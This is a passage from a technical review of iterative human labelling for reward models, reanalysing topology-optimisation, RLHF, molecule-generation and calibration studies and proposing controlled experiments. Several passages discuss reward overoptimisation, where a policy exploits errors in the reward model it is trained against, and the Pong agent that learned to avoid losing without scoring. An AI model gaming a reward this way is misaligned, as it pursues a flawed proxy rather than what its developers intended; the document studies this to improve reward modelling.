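| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary defects, original to first round | 17.0 points | 3.9 points | 4.3 |
| Boundary defects, first to second round | 2.7 points | 3.7 points | 0.7 |
| Floating material, first to second round | 2.7 points | 1.9 points | 1.4 |

If a round of labelling had no effect, a difference of at least 0.7 standard errors in either direction would still appear about half the time, one of at least 1.4 about one time in six, and one of at least 4.3 less than once in 10,000 times. The strong evidence that human feedback reduces boundary defects therefore comes from the first round. Kim and colleagues say that the second-round gains confirm the value of iterative refinement, but these numbers don't support so strong a claim.

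The slight rise in floating material after the first round is also weak evidence, because a two-point difference at rates of around 5% to 7% is only about one standard error. The rise could still be real, since the method treats the two defects as independent and the researchers acknowledge that they may interact. For instance, guidance might repair a boundary defect by adding material at a support, but create a floating piece by not connecting that material to the rest of the structure.

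Detecting second-round gains of this size would take a much larger test. An 80% chance of finding a drop from 31.3% to 28.7% at the usual 5% significance level would require about 4,600 structures per system, and the same chance of finding a drop from 7.3% to 4.67% would require about 1,200. The fish experiment was on that scale, with 5,000 images used for each figure.

A test of that size would not need human judges for isolated islands, because a program can find them in a finished picture by checking which pixels connect. *HPG-Diff*, by Yang, Yuan and colleagues, builds connectivity into the guidance as a differentiable constraint. Kim and colleagues describe broken or weakly attached members as harder to detect automatically, so human labels probably add more for those faults, but their published rates combine them with islands.

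### Structures that share the same conditions

The standard errors above treat all structures as independent, but the researchers tested every system on the same 100 sets of loads and supports. Some of these conditions are probably harder than others for every system. A paired test would compare the systems condition by condition, so differences in difficulty would cancel out.

As a hypothetical example, 20 of the 100 conditions might produce a boundary defect every time under both systems. To match the published totals, structures for the other 80 conditions would have to fail 14.2% of the time after the first round and 10.8% after the second. Those 20 conditions would add no uncertainty to the difference. If the second round helped the other 80 equally, the standard error would fall from 3.7 to 2.4 points. The gain would then be 1.1 standard errors, which is still unconvincing.

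The published spreads allow a rough version of this calculation. The paper gives boundary defect rates of 31.3% ± 3.51 after the first round and 28.7% ± 5.03 after the second, without explaining the ± values. They match the standard deviation of three batches of 100 structures, presumably with one structure per condition in each batch. The only whole-number counts that fit are 28, 31 and 35 defects after the first round and 24, 28 and 34 after the second. If every batch covers the same 100 conditions, differences in difficulty between conditions do not contribute to the spread between batches. The gain has a standard error of 3.5 points based on that spread, and is only 0.8 standard errors in size. A paired test would therefore probably not have changed the conclusion about boundary defects.

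Floating material is less clear-cut. The same reasoning gives batch counts of 7, 7 and 8 after the first round and 4, 4 and 6 after the second. The gain is about 3.6 standard errors, but because the spread is estimated from so few batches, the usual threshold for significance is about 3.2 rather than 2. The counts within each system are closer together than expected if every condition were equally prone to floating material, which suggests that the same few conditions cause most of the failures. In the extreme case, the same seven or so conditions would fail in every batch, and the second round would have fixed about three of them. That could be a real improvement on those three but not good evidence about 100 new conditions. Publishing the results for each condition would show how concentrated the failures were.

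### What else changed in the second round

Even a clear improvement in the topology experiment would not have shown that labelling guided structures caused it, because the second round also increased the number of labels and replaced one classifier per defect with the average of two. Averaging can lower errors by itself, because the mistakes of two networks partly cancel. The fish experiment avoided this complication by retraining a single model on all the labels.

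Kim and colleagues also don't say how many labels they collected in the second round. For the initial classifiers, they mention a few dozen labelled examples per defect. If the second round added a similar number, it would have roughly doubled the training data, and for the fish, doubling the number of unguided labels was enough to cut the share of bad samples from 17.8% to 10.7%.

Two more experiments would separate these explanations. In the first, people would label the same number of additional structures from the original TopoDiff, and researchers would fine-tune and average as before. Any remaining advantage of the published system would then come from labelling guided structures. In the second, researchers would average two classifiers trained on the first-round labels from different random starting points, which would show how much averaging contributes without new labels.

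### Why the fish gained more

Chance alone does not explain why the second round helped so much less with structures than with fish. Assuming independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change in boundary defects runs from an increase of about 5 percentage points to a decrease of about 10, which would be a cut of about a third. The second round of fish labels cut the share of bad samples by 58%. A cut of that size would have lowered boundary defects to about 13%, which would have been easy to detect with 300 structures per system.

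One likely reason is that boundary defects are harder to learn. Faces look similar across the fish pictures, but whether a beam ends in the right place depends on the loads and supports, so a few dozen labels have to cover many different situations. The fish model was also trained with a pessimistic loss, which made it respond strongly to newly labelled false acceptances, while the topology loss weights good and bad samples equally. Averaging weakens the correction further, because half of the final score still comes from the first-round classifier. If the first-round classifier scores a detached beam 0.9 and the fine-tuned version scores it 0.1, the average is 0.5.

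The remaining defects may also have causes other than classifier errors. In the case studies by Kim and colleagues, structures attached better to their supports when the boundary guidance was stronger, so the guidance may have been too weak in some of the 86 failures. For other conditions, TopoDiff may rarely generate a properly attached structure for guidance to favour. The evaluator has already labelled all 86 as bad, so running the averaged classifier on them would show how many are false acceptances that more labels could help correct.

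## Repeated human labelling in language model training

Since 2019, language model developers have collected far more labels on their models' latest outputs than the fish and topology experiments used, often tens of thousands of comparisons at a time. Later reward models usually do better, but a new round of labels can help in several ways:

- Label count: the reward model has more examples to learn from.
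- Generator quality: the newer generator writes better responses, so people compare good responses with other good ones and the reward model learns finer distinctions.
- Match: the labels describe outputs of the generator that the reward model will have to score.

If generator quality explained the gains, developers could label the outputs of any strong model once and keep using those labels. They would need new human labels after every change to the generator only if the gains came from matching the labelled samples to the generator.

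### Labels collected only at the start

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested the value of fresh labels on simulated robots and Atari games. Their reward model learned from comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. Labelling normally continued while the policy trained, so later clips showed its current behaviour. In one variant, all the labels were for clips from the beginning of training. Both versions used 700 labels for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game.

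The variant trained only on early labels performed poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis video game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, probably because the untrained policy moved at random and its clips showed little skilled play.

In this test, a program labelled each pair of clips by choosing the one with the higher true reward. Label count and human error therefore cannot explain the result, but the generator's quality and how closely its clips match trained play both could, because random play is much worse than trained play and looks very different from it. A language model's first outputs usually include many acceptable responses, so early labels should be less inadequate there.

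### Online and offline labels for summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison with human labels in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers saw four responses and picked the best.

For the offline version, people labelled only the original model's responses. For the online version, they also labelled responses from the policy as it trained. The researchers retrained the online reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far. Labellers then compared the two resulting policies on 1,024 inputs per task, with three people judging each input.

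| Task | Labels per version | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |
| Positive story continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive story continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit summaries, but its results table gives 64%. Both figures exceed 50% by much more than the sampling error of about 1.5 points.

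Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. On Reddit posts, the online policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Extra labels should not make a policy worse, so this 10-point gap from an even split is probably noise. The online advantage of 14 or 15 points is not much larger, though it appears on both summary datasets, which mildly supports a real effect. The online policy also led by three points on an automatic measure of word overlap for news summaries, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap could be largely noise.

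On the style tasks, policies trained on 5,000 offline labels did about as well as policies trained on 20,000. The first few thousand labels seem to have been enough to train the reward model, so new labels had little to correct.

As in the Atari test, the label counts were equal, so the number of labels can't explain the summary results. The remaining explanations are the generator's quality and how closely the labelled samples matched the policy's own. The same workforce provided the training labels and the final judgements, so the judgements may partly reflect how well the policy had learned the labellers' habits. Labellers preferred the online policy's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, a result that is hard to take at face value.

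Ziegler and colleagues found continuous labelling difficult to run. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole process, and data from careless labellers could enter training before anyone noticed. They recommended working in batches by training a reward model, freezing it while training the policy, and then collecting the next batch from the new policy.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe roughly weekly updates at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The helpfulness comparisons came from three kinds of generator:

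| Generator | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Initial assistant, before any training against a reward model | 44,000 |
| Initial assistant, showing the best of several responses (usually 16) according to an early reward model | 52,000 |
| Policies trained against reward models and updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 |

Bai and colleagues wanted labels on trained policies because their reward models were less reliable at high scores. If a comparison-based reward model is well calibrated, people should prefer the higher-scoring of two responses 88% of the time when the scores differ by 2. The models trained on helpfulness data were close to well calibrated on held-out data, but they were less accurate when both responses scored highly. The researchers point out that high-scoring responses were rare in the training data and that good responses are harder to tell apart.

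They also tested whether a policy would exploit a reward model's errors. They split the labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model it was trained against gave it higher scores than the other did, which is a sign of overoptimisation. The test probably understates the problem, because two models trained on the same kind of data can share errors.

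After the weekly rounds, the final reward model picked the preferred response in 74% of held-out comparisons from the initial assistant, 70% from the best-of-several responses and 67% from the trained policies. Comparisons between better responses are harder, so accuracy can fall on each new batch even if the reward model is improving. To measure whether new labels helped, developers need to test the old and new models on the same batch.

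The final reward model still predicted larger gains than crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the gap arose because the predictions used responses to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held new ones in which the tested policies wrote every reply. More labels on the policy's outputs would not necessarily correct errors caused by this shift in inputs.

#### The controlled comparison

Bai and colleagues tested whether the newer data was better or just more plentiful by training two reward models on equal numbers of comparisons. One used the 44,000 from the initial assistant, and the other used about 15,000 from each kind of generator. They then trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model.

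This is the strongest evidence from human labels that, for language models, comparisons from improved generators are more useful than the same number from the initial one. It doesn't show that they are more useful because they match the policy being trained. A third of the mixed data came from picking the best of several responses, which requires a reward model but no policy training, and those comparisons might account for much of the gain. The comparisons from trained policies also came from earlier policies, not the one being trained in the experiment.

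Two other differences complicate the comparison. The prompts for policy training came partly from each reward model's own dataset, so the two policies were trained on different conversations. Bai and colleagues also think that their crowdworkers probably got better during the project, so the later labels may have been more reliable regardless of which samples were labelled.

The number of labels probably mattered little at this scale. According to a formula the researchers fitted to their helpfulness data, doubling the number of comparisons raises reward model accuracy by at most about one percentage point. In the fish experiment, which started with only 20 labels, doubling them made a much larger difference.

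### Llama 2 and Safe RLHF

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models. Annotators wrote prompts and chose between responses from two model variants, supplying new labels each week. Before each new round of training, Meta gathered labels on responses from the latest models, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate on outputs unlike its training data. Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model this way.

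Reward model accuracy rose as the weekly batches accumulated and had not levelled off by the end. However, every batch both added labels and came from newer models, so the trend does not show how much of the gain came from the extra labels alone. The responses in each pair also became harder to tell apart over time, and accuracy depends heavily on how different they are. The final helpfulness model was right in 80.7% of cases where annotators considered one response significantly better, but only 54.7% where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

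Meta used a second reward model, trained on public preference data, to check for overoptimisation. The two models' scores did not diverge, and the researchers suggest that repeatedly updating Meta's own reward model may have helped. Testing this would have required training a policy for just as long against a reward model that was never updated.

Older data remained useful. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' responses in the reward models' training data after seeing no harm from them. The third version of the generator, trained only on selected responses from the second, became worse at writing rhymes. Meta fixed this by adding the best responses from all earlier versions.

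For safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs and both were safe in 47%, which comparisons alone would not have shown.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, describes three rounds of training that produced the models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. A reward model scored helpfulness and a separate cost model scored harm. The cost model was trained on both comparisons between responses and labels marking each response as harmful or harmless. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises this combination because, given two harmless responses, training on comparisons still pushes the cost of one above the other. Its examples include two safe responses that the Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe. The comparisons and labels are in tension but do not contradict each other, since two responses can have different costs and both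 fall below the threshold for harm.

The fresh labels' contribution to the progress from one Beaver model to the next cannot be isolated, because the generator and the labels changed together. The researchers also added a regularisation penalty to reward model training after the first round.

### Isolating the effect of match

None of these designs separates match from generator quality:

| Comparison | Equal label counts | Generators of equal quality | Further complication |
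|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: labels throughout or only at the start | Yes | No | A program supplied the labels |
| Ziegler and colleagues: online or offline labels | Yes | No | Large variation between training runs |
| Bai and colleagues: mixed or initial-assistant data | Yes | No | Different prompts, and possibly better annotators |
| *Llama 2*: successive batches | No | No | Later pairs were harder to judge |
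| *Safe RLHF*: successive rounds | No | No | Training settings changed |

The fish experiment has the same limitation, because the guided images were both better than the unguided ones and closer to the images the reward model would score.

A crossed experiment could separate the effect of labelling a policy's own outputs from the effects of label quantity and generator quality. Researchers would train two policies of similar quality against different reward models, then have the same people label equal numbers of outputs from each. They would update one copy of the first policy's reward model with labels on that policy's outputs, and another copy with labels on the other policy's outputs. Because both sets of labels would be the same size and cover outputs of similar quality, any advantage from using the first policy's own outputs would be due to their match with that policy.

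Razin and colleagues provide the closest comparison. Each of their two reward models did better than the other on the kind of responses it had been trained on. This suggests that a reward model is more accurate when the responses it scores are like those it was trained on, but it doesn't show this for responses from a policy already trained against a reward model.

### Why a fixed dataset can fall short

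*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Xiong and colleagues, gives a theory of when fresh labels help. It models each response as a single decision that earns a reward, minus a KL penalty for departing from the original model. The main condition for learning from a fixed dataset is coverage, which means the comparisons must already contain enough information about the responses the best policy would give.

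A simple version of the argument assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, $R(x,a) = \theta^\top \phi(x,a)$. A comparison between responses $a$ and $b$ then carries information about the weights $\theta$ only through the difference $z = \phi(x,a) - \phi(x,b)$. If two responses are equally polite, for example, the choice between them says nothing about the value of politeness. Add up the information from all comparisons in a matrix

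$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The uncertainty about the reward difference between two new responses, whose features differ by $v$, is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$. It shrinks as labelled pairs that differ in the direction $v$ accumulate. Any number of labels on pairs that never differ in that direction leaves it unchanged.

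Suppose the best responses ask the user for a missing detail, but only 1 in 10,000 of the original model's responses does so. A dataset of 44,000 comparisons contains 88,000 of the model's responses, and about nine of them would ask. If training raises the share to 5%, 1,000 comparisons from the newly trained model would contain about 100 such responses.

The KL penalty determines how severe the problem can be. The ideal policy weights each original response by $e^{R/\beta}$, so if rewards for a prompt span a range $S$, no response becomes more than $e^{S/\beta}$ times as common as it was originally. For $S = 5$, the limit is about 150 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.5$. With a strong penalty, the original outputs cover the ideal policy reasonably well. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which guarantees almost nothing about coverage.

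Xiong and colleagues design algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset, from fresh labels, or from a fixed dataset followed by fresh labels. They handle uncertainty with two standard principles, pessimism and optimism. Pessimism lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data covers poorly, so that the policy avoids them. Optimism favours uncertain responses that might be good, so that people label them.

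Optimism matters because collecting new data does not automatically extend coverage. Labellers may never see the samples that are wrongly rejected, as in the fish example. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) analyses a procedure in which two policies answer every prompt in each round. A labeller compares the two answers, and the data from all rounds so far determines the next pair of policies. Each round uses a large batch of prompts because updating a language model is expensive.

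#### Simulated labels

In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, their methods outperformed established ones that learn from fixed data, which supports the theory. But a model supplied the labels, as it did in *RLHF Workflow* by Dong and colleagues (2024), so both studies simulated human relabelling.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) shows the advantage of fresh judgements in a simulation where a large reward model served as the true judge. Offline training used a fixed dataset labelled by that judge, while online training optimised the policy directly for the judge's preferences. Online training performed better in all the settings tested, with two algorithms and with models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

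According to the paper, online training does not necessarily perform better when only human-labelled data is available, because developers must then train a new reward model, which can have errors of its own. Simulated labellers also apply the same criteria in every round, whereas people can tire, change their standards or be misled by a trained model's persuasive answers.

### Current practice

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes repeated rounds of human labelling as effective but expensive and slow. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that describes practice as of 2026, Lambert writes that a relatively small contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems, and hope the data will improve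 their model by the fourth or fifth week.

These contracts make it harder to keep labels matched to the generator. Companies schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead, so a developer whose new model is late can't always postpone the labelling. Some teams end up paying for comparisons of outputs from models they have little confidence in.

Lambert considers it important to label outputs from the current family of models, but acknowledges that the need for this is not well documented. He cites recent research and reports on *Llama 2* and early versions of Anthropic's Claude. Those reports show that developers who used repeated rounds of labelling obtained good models, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

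Many teams new to this kind of training now skip human preference data and use judgements from AI models or existing reward models. In mathematics, a program can often check whether an answer is correct, so nobody has to compare answers. Much of the remaining human work is writing prompts or handling tasks that are difficult for the best models. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI preference data for the latest models is unknown. He also knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison by Bai and colleagues on a current model.

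Many applications still collect binary labels on current outputs by letting users give the deployed model's responses a thumbs up or thumbs down. Some developers may train on this feedback, while others use it only to compare models.

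## Whether the gains extend to unfamiliar inputs

Second-round labels cover structures that guidance produced for particular loads and supports, so they can directly correct the reward model's errors on such structures. They help with other loads only if what the reward model learns from them also applies to those loads.

Suppose every labelled structure is fixed to a wall on the left, and annotators reject those with a gap between the beam and the wall. A classifier could fit these labels equally well by learning that material must touch its support or that an empty strip along the left edge is a defect. Only the first rule would also catch a beam that stops short of a support at the bottom. The second would also reject sound structures that don't need to reach the left edge.

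More labels of the same kind cannot separate the two rules. The boundary classifier is a function $\hat r(x, c)$ of the picture $x$ and the loads and supports $c$. Labels collected under one condition $c_0$ constrain only $\hat r(x, c_0)$, and all functions that agree there have the same training loss. The scores under other conditions then depend on the network's architecture and training procedure. Spreading 20 labels over 20 conditions would give less information about each condition, but a few examples with supports in other places would be enough to rule out the left-edge rule.

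Kim and colleagues showed annotators grids of structures, and all the structures in a grid had the same loads and supports. The few dozen labels used to train each classifier may therefore cover only a handful of conditions. The floating-material classifier should transfer to new conditions more easily than the boundary classifier, because floating material is a defect whatever the loads are.

### The claim about topology

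According to Kim and colleagues, the second round of labels improves generalisation both in and out of distribution. Their only evidence specific to out-of-distribution inputs is a set of pictures in which guidance repairs structures with both boundary defects and floating material. These pictures appear before the paper introduces the second round as an extension, so the first-round reward models probably produced them, though the researchers don't say so explicitly. If so, the pictures are not evidence about the second round.

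They are also weak evidence about the first round. The researchers picked conditions where TopoDiff's output had failed, so a fresh unguided sample would often have looked better too. Across random conditions, about half of TopoDiff's structures have no boundary defect. It is also unclear whether these conditions are out-of-distribution relative to the labelled conditions or to TopoDiff's own training data. In the second case, the generator itself might have trouble producing sound structures. Elsewhere, the researchers make the narrower claim that the reward model generalises well within TopoDiff's "structure space".

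The measured failure rates are more informative, but they cover a milder shift. The 100 test conditions were drawn at random from the TopoDiff dataset, and the researchers describe the examples they show as unseen during training. The large drop in boundary defects after the first round therefore suggests that the benefit of a few dozen labels can extend to new loads of a familiar type. For the second round, the researchers averaged over all 100 conditions without separating familiar from unfamiliar ones, so even a clear gain would not have shown improvement on the unfamiliar ones. They could still check for this by sorting the existing judgements by how closely each condition resembles the labelled ones.

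### Molecules unlike the training data

*Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (Nahal, Menke and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a reward model scored molecules unlike those in its original data. The researchers wanted molecules that bind to DRD2, a dopamine receptor. Their reward model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It started with 240 labelled molecules built on only two core structures. They then trained a generator to produce molecules with high predicted binding, good general drug-likeness and a low risk of disturbing the heart rhythm. A separate model, the "oracle", supplied the values they treated as true.

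To choose molecules for labelling, they started from those with a predicted binding probability above 0.5. They then estimated how much a label on each one would reduce uncertainty about the most promising molecules:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[\, I(y;\, y_* \mid x, x_*) \,\big].$$

Here $x_*$ is one of the 1,000 highest-scoring molecules, $y$ and $y_*$ are the unknown labels of $x$ and $x_*$, and $I$ is the mutual information between those labels, which measures how much knowing one would reduce uncertainty about the other. A molecule with a very uncertain label still gets a low value if knowing that label would not reduce uncertainty about the labels of the highest-scoring molecules.

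Three chemists each worked with their own copy of the system and labelled 50 molecules a round for three rounds. They used a slider to show how strongly they agreed that a molecule would bind. Positions above the midpoint counted as "binds", and more confident answers had more weight in retraining. The table gives averages for the 500 highest-scoring molecules at the end.

| Labels from | Predicted binding | Binding according to the oracle | Mean absolute error |
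|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Chemist 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Chemist 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Chemist 3 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

All three sets of labels made the predictions more accurate. With the first two chemists' labels, this was mostly because the predictions fell, and the molecules were not significantly more likely to bind. Only the third chemist's labels led to clearly better molecules.

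The first two chemists had misunderstood the question, which asked how much they would "prioritize" a molecule as a DRD2 binder. The first chemist, who had never worked with DRD2, favoured molecules that looked stable and easy to make. The generator's molecules did become easier to make, so the reward model had learned the chemist's actual criterion. The researchers reworded the question for the third chemist, who also had more experience in medicinal chemistry, so it is unclear whether the wording or the expertise made the difference. All three chemists co-authored the paper.

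Random errors did less damage than this misunderstanding, because they partly cancel across labels, while a misread question biases many labels in the same direction. In simulations, Nahal and colleagues replaced the chemists' labels with the oracle's binding probabilities plus random noise (standard deviation 0.3). With the same three objectives, 200 of these noisy labels reduced the error from 0.42 to between 0.19 and 0.25, depending on how the researchers selected the molecules. Choosing at random from the high-scoring pool did as well as the formula above.

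The generator received no prompt or load, so all of the shift came from optimisation. Even so, the corrections did not extend far beyond the labelled molecules. In the simulations, the error dropped sharply after each update, then rose again as the generator produced molecules unlike those just labelled.

Part of the improvement may also have come from the generator staying closer to familiar molecules. The researchers measured each reward model's error on the molecules that its own generator produced. In simulations with binding as the only objective, labelling raised the generated molecules' average similarity to their nearest neighbours in the original training data from 0.41 to 0.49. More familiar molecules are easier to score, even for a reward model that has not improved. In another task about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, forcing the generator to stay close to the training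 data gave a lower error than labelling did, but it severely limited the kinds of molecules the generator could explore. Scoring one fixed set of unfamiliar molecules with the old and new reward models would show how much the reward model itself had improved.

*Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front* (2025) reports an even larger improvement using labels from quantum simulations instead of people. Labelling generated molecules and retraining the predictor reduced its error on such molecules by a factor of up to 19. This figure also covers only the generator's own output, so it doesn't show how well the predictor would do on molecules from another source.

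### Reward models tested on other datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset of comparisons and tested them on others with the same broad aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from the original labels and then labels new examples for a larger model. They did not collect a second round of human labels, but their results show whether a gain on familiar data predicts a gain on other datasets.

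Gains usually carried over, but their size was hard to predict. With the standard training method, the larger model was more accurate than the small one in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. One model gained 3.1 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on and nothing on another harmlessness dataset. Another gained only 0.5 points on its own dataset but more than 5 on each of two others. Some of the gains on unfamiliar datasets probably came from the larger model's pretraining rather than the labels.

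Le and colleagues also compared these models with equally large ones trained on the original labels of the test dataset. The weak-to-strong models were on average 1.0 points less accurate on familiar datasets and 6.4 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones. The second gap has two parts:

$$\underbrace{5.22}_{\text{training on a different dataset}} + \underbrace{1.15}_{\text{labels from the small model}} = 6.37.$$

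Replacing the small model's labels with the original ones would therefore close less than a fifth of the gap. The researchers' method, which keeps the larger model's internal representations close to their pretrained state, reduced the second part to 0.23 points. The first part is the same for every method because it is the difference between models trained only on original labels. This suggests that, with repeated labelling, a reward model can become nearly as good as its labels allow on familiar inputs and still make many errors on unfamiliar ones.

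The 5.22 points probably overstate the effect of new inputs, because the datasets also differ in response style and labelling rules. UltraFeedback, for example, takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings, while other datasets use human judgements. If two datasets disagree about which response is better, a reward model cannot match both. Transfer may be easier in topology optimisation, where people can apply the same criteria under every load.

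### Calibration that held without new labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, describe a reward model that stayed fairly well calibrated as the policy changed, without any relabelling. It is a language model with 26 billion parameters that estimates the probability $p$ that the final answer to a maths problem is correct. The researchers adjusted this probability with two fitted parameters, $a$ and $b$:

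$$r = \sigma\big(a \,\mathrm{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

They fitted the parameters to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, kept those parameters fixed, and then used $r$ as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

The researchers used an answer key to check all 25,600 answers that the policy gave during training. The reward model's expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a reward model that used the ordinary next-word probabilities of the same underlying language model. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so there was no sign of overoptimisation. The policy's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when the researchers trained it with the answer key.

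Harder problems worsened the reward model's estimates more than the changes in the policy did. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed. On average, the reward model gave the policy's answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% of them were.

A change in the share of correct answers could explain part of this error. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct. If that share changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and nothing else changes, the log-odds of every score need the same correction:

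$$\log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Going from 36% to 17% gives a log-odds correction of about −1.0, which turns a score of 0.50 into 0.27. By the same reasoning, scores should be too low on the full set of problems, where the policy was right much more often, and they were. But the reward model was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on the hard problems, which adding a constant cannot fix. The chance that a random correct answer outscored a random incorrect one was 0.96 on the full set and 0.89 on the hard problems.

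The researchers also tried the maths calibration on four other subjects without retraining a policy. It reduced the calibration error in all of them, but the error for code was still 0.142. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled code answers lowered it to 0.090. A small batch of labels from the new subject therefore helped even a reward model with extensive pretraining.

These results come from one training run per reward, using a single small policy trained on maths and a reward model built by the researchers' company. A classifier trained on a few dozen pictures has much less general knowledge to draw on, so it might not stay as well calibrated. Without an answer key, developers would also need human labels to check its calibration.

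### A test that would separate the two effects

An experiment with TopoDiff could show whether labels on guided structures help with unfamiliar loads:

1. Choose two sets of loads and supports, both common in TopoDiff's training data. One set might have supports only on the left and right edges, and the other only at the top and bottom. Collect all training labels from the first set.
2. Train a first-round reward model on unguided structures.
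3. Make two updated versions with the same number of additional labels, for example 40 each. Version A uses labels on more unguided structures, and version B uses labels on structures guided by the first-round model. Keep everything else about the training the same.
4. Guide TopoDiff with each version on new conditions from both sets. Have people judge the structures without knowing which version produced them.

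This gives four failure rates:

| | Left and right supports (familiar) | Top and bottom supports (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: extra labels on unguided structures | $A_1$ | $A_2$ |
| Version B: extra labels on guided structures | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |

The benefit of labelling guided structures is $A_1 - B_1$ on familiar conditions and $A_2 - B_2$ on unfamiliar ones. Similar positive values would mean the benefit carries over. If only the first is positive, the reward model has probably learned what particular defects look like. A negative second value would mean the labels made the guided generator worse on unfamiliar supports, as the left-edge rule would.

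If failure rates are around 30%, researchers would need about 330 structures per cell of the table to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit on one set. To detect a 10-point difference between the two benefits, they would need about 660 per cell, or 2,640 in total. Labelling that many would take about four and a half hours at the pace of the annotators in the topology experiment. The researchers should use different loads for each structure within a cell and repeat the experiment with several fresh sets of training labels, because reward models trained on so few examples can vary a lot.

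A third version could also use 40 extra labels, but on unguided structures with top and bottom supports. If it failed much less often on those supports than version B, developers who expect unfamiliar loads should label a wider range of conditions before paying for another round of labels on familiar ones.

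## Combining first-round and later reward models

Once people have labelled a second batch of samples, developers can discard the first-round reward model, or they can combine the two rounds' labels, reward model outputs or reward model weights.

| Combine | Method | Keeps | Can lose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Pool all rounds and retrain | Every label | Nothing, though a large early round can outweigh a small later one | Training time that grows each round |
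| Labels | Retrain on a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Some labels from every round | Whatever the omitted labels covered | Constant training time |
| Labels | Retrain on the newest round only | The newest labels | Defects that have become rare in recent samples | Constant training time |
| Outputs | Run every model and combine the scores | Every model's scores, including its errors | Part of a correction, under some rules | One network per round during sampling |
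| Weights | Average the models' parameters | Roughly the average of their scores | Part of each correction | One network during sampling |
| Weights | Fine-tune the old model on new labels | Whatever the training does not overwrite | Earlier lessons | One network and a short training run |

Pooling the labels from all rounds takes the most training, but computing is usually cheap compared with labelling. If each of four rounds adds 1,000 labels and developers retrain from scratch each time with one pass through the data, pooling means processing 10,000 labels in total, counting repeats, compared with 4,000 if they use only the newest labels.

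Combining outputs instead adds computation during sampling. Guidance requires a gradient from every model at each denoising step, so using two networks roughly doubles the reward model computation.

Fine-tuning takes little compute, but its loss covers only the new samples, so it doesn't penalise changes in the scores of old ones. Kim and colleagues averaged the old model's outputs with the new model's, which preserves what the old model had learned but also its mistakes.

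### One sample under different rules

Suppose a structure has a defect that the first-round model misses, giving a score of $r_1 = 0.9$, and that the second-round model has learned to detect, giving $r_2 = 0.1$. The mean of the two scores is 0.5, their product is 0.09 and their minimum is 0.1. The mean cannot fall below $r_1/2$, so even a second-round score of zero would leave this structure at 0.45.

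Guidance follows the gradient of the log score. Since $\nabla r = r\,\nabla \log r$, the gradient for the mean is

$$\nabla \log \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2} = \frac{\nabla r_1 + \nabla r_2}{r_1 + r_2} = \frac{r_1 \nabla \log r_1 + r_2 \nabla \log r_2}{r_1 + r_2}.$$

Each model's log gradient is weighted by that model's score. Here the model that misses the defect gets a weight of 0.9, and the other gets 0.1.

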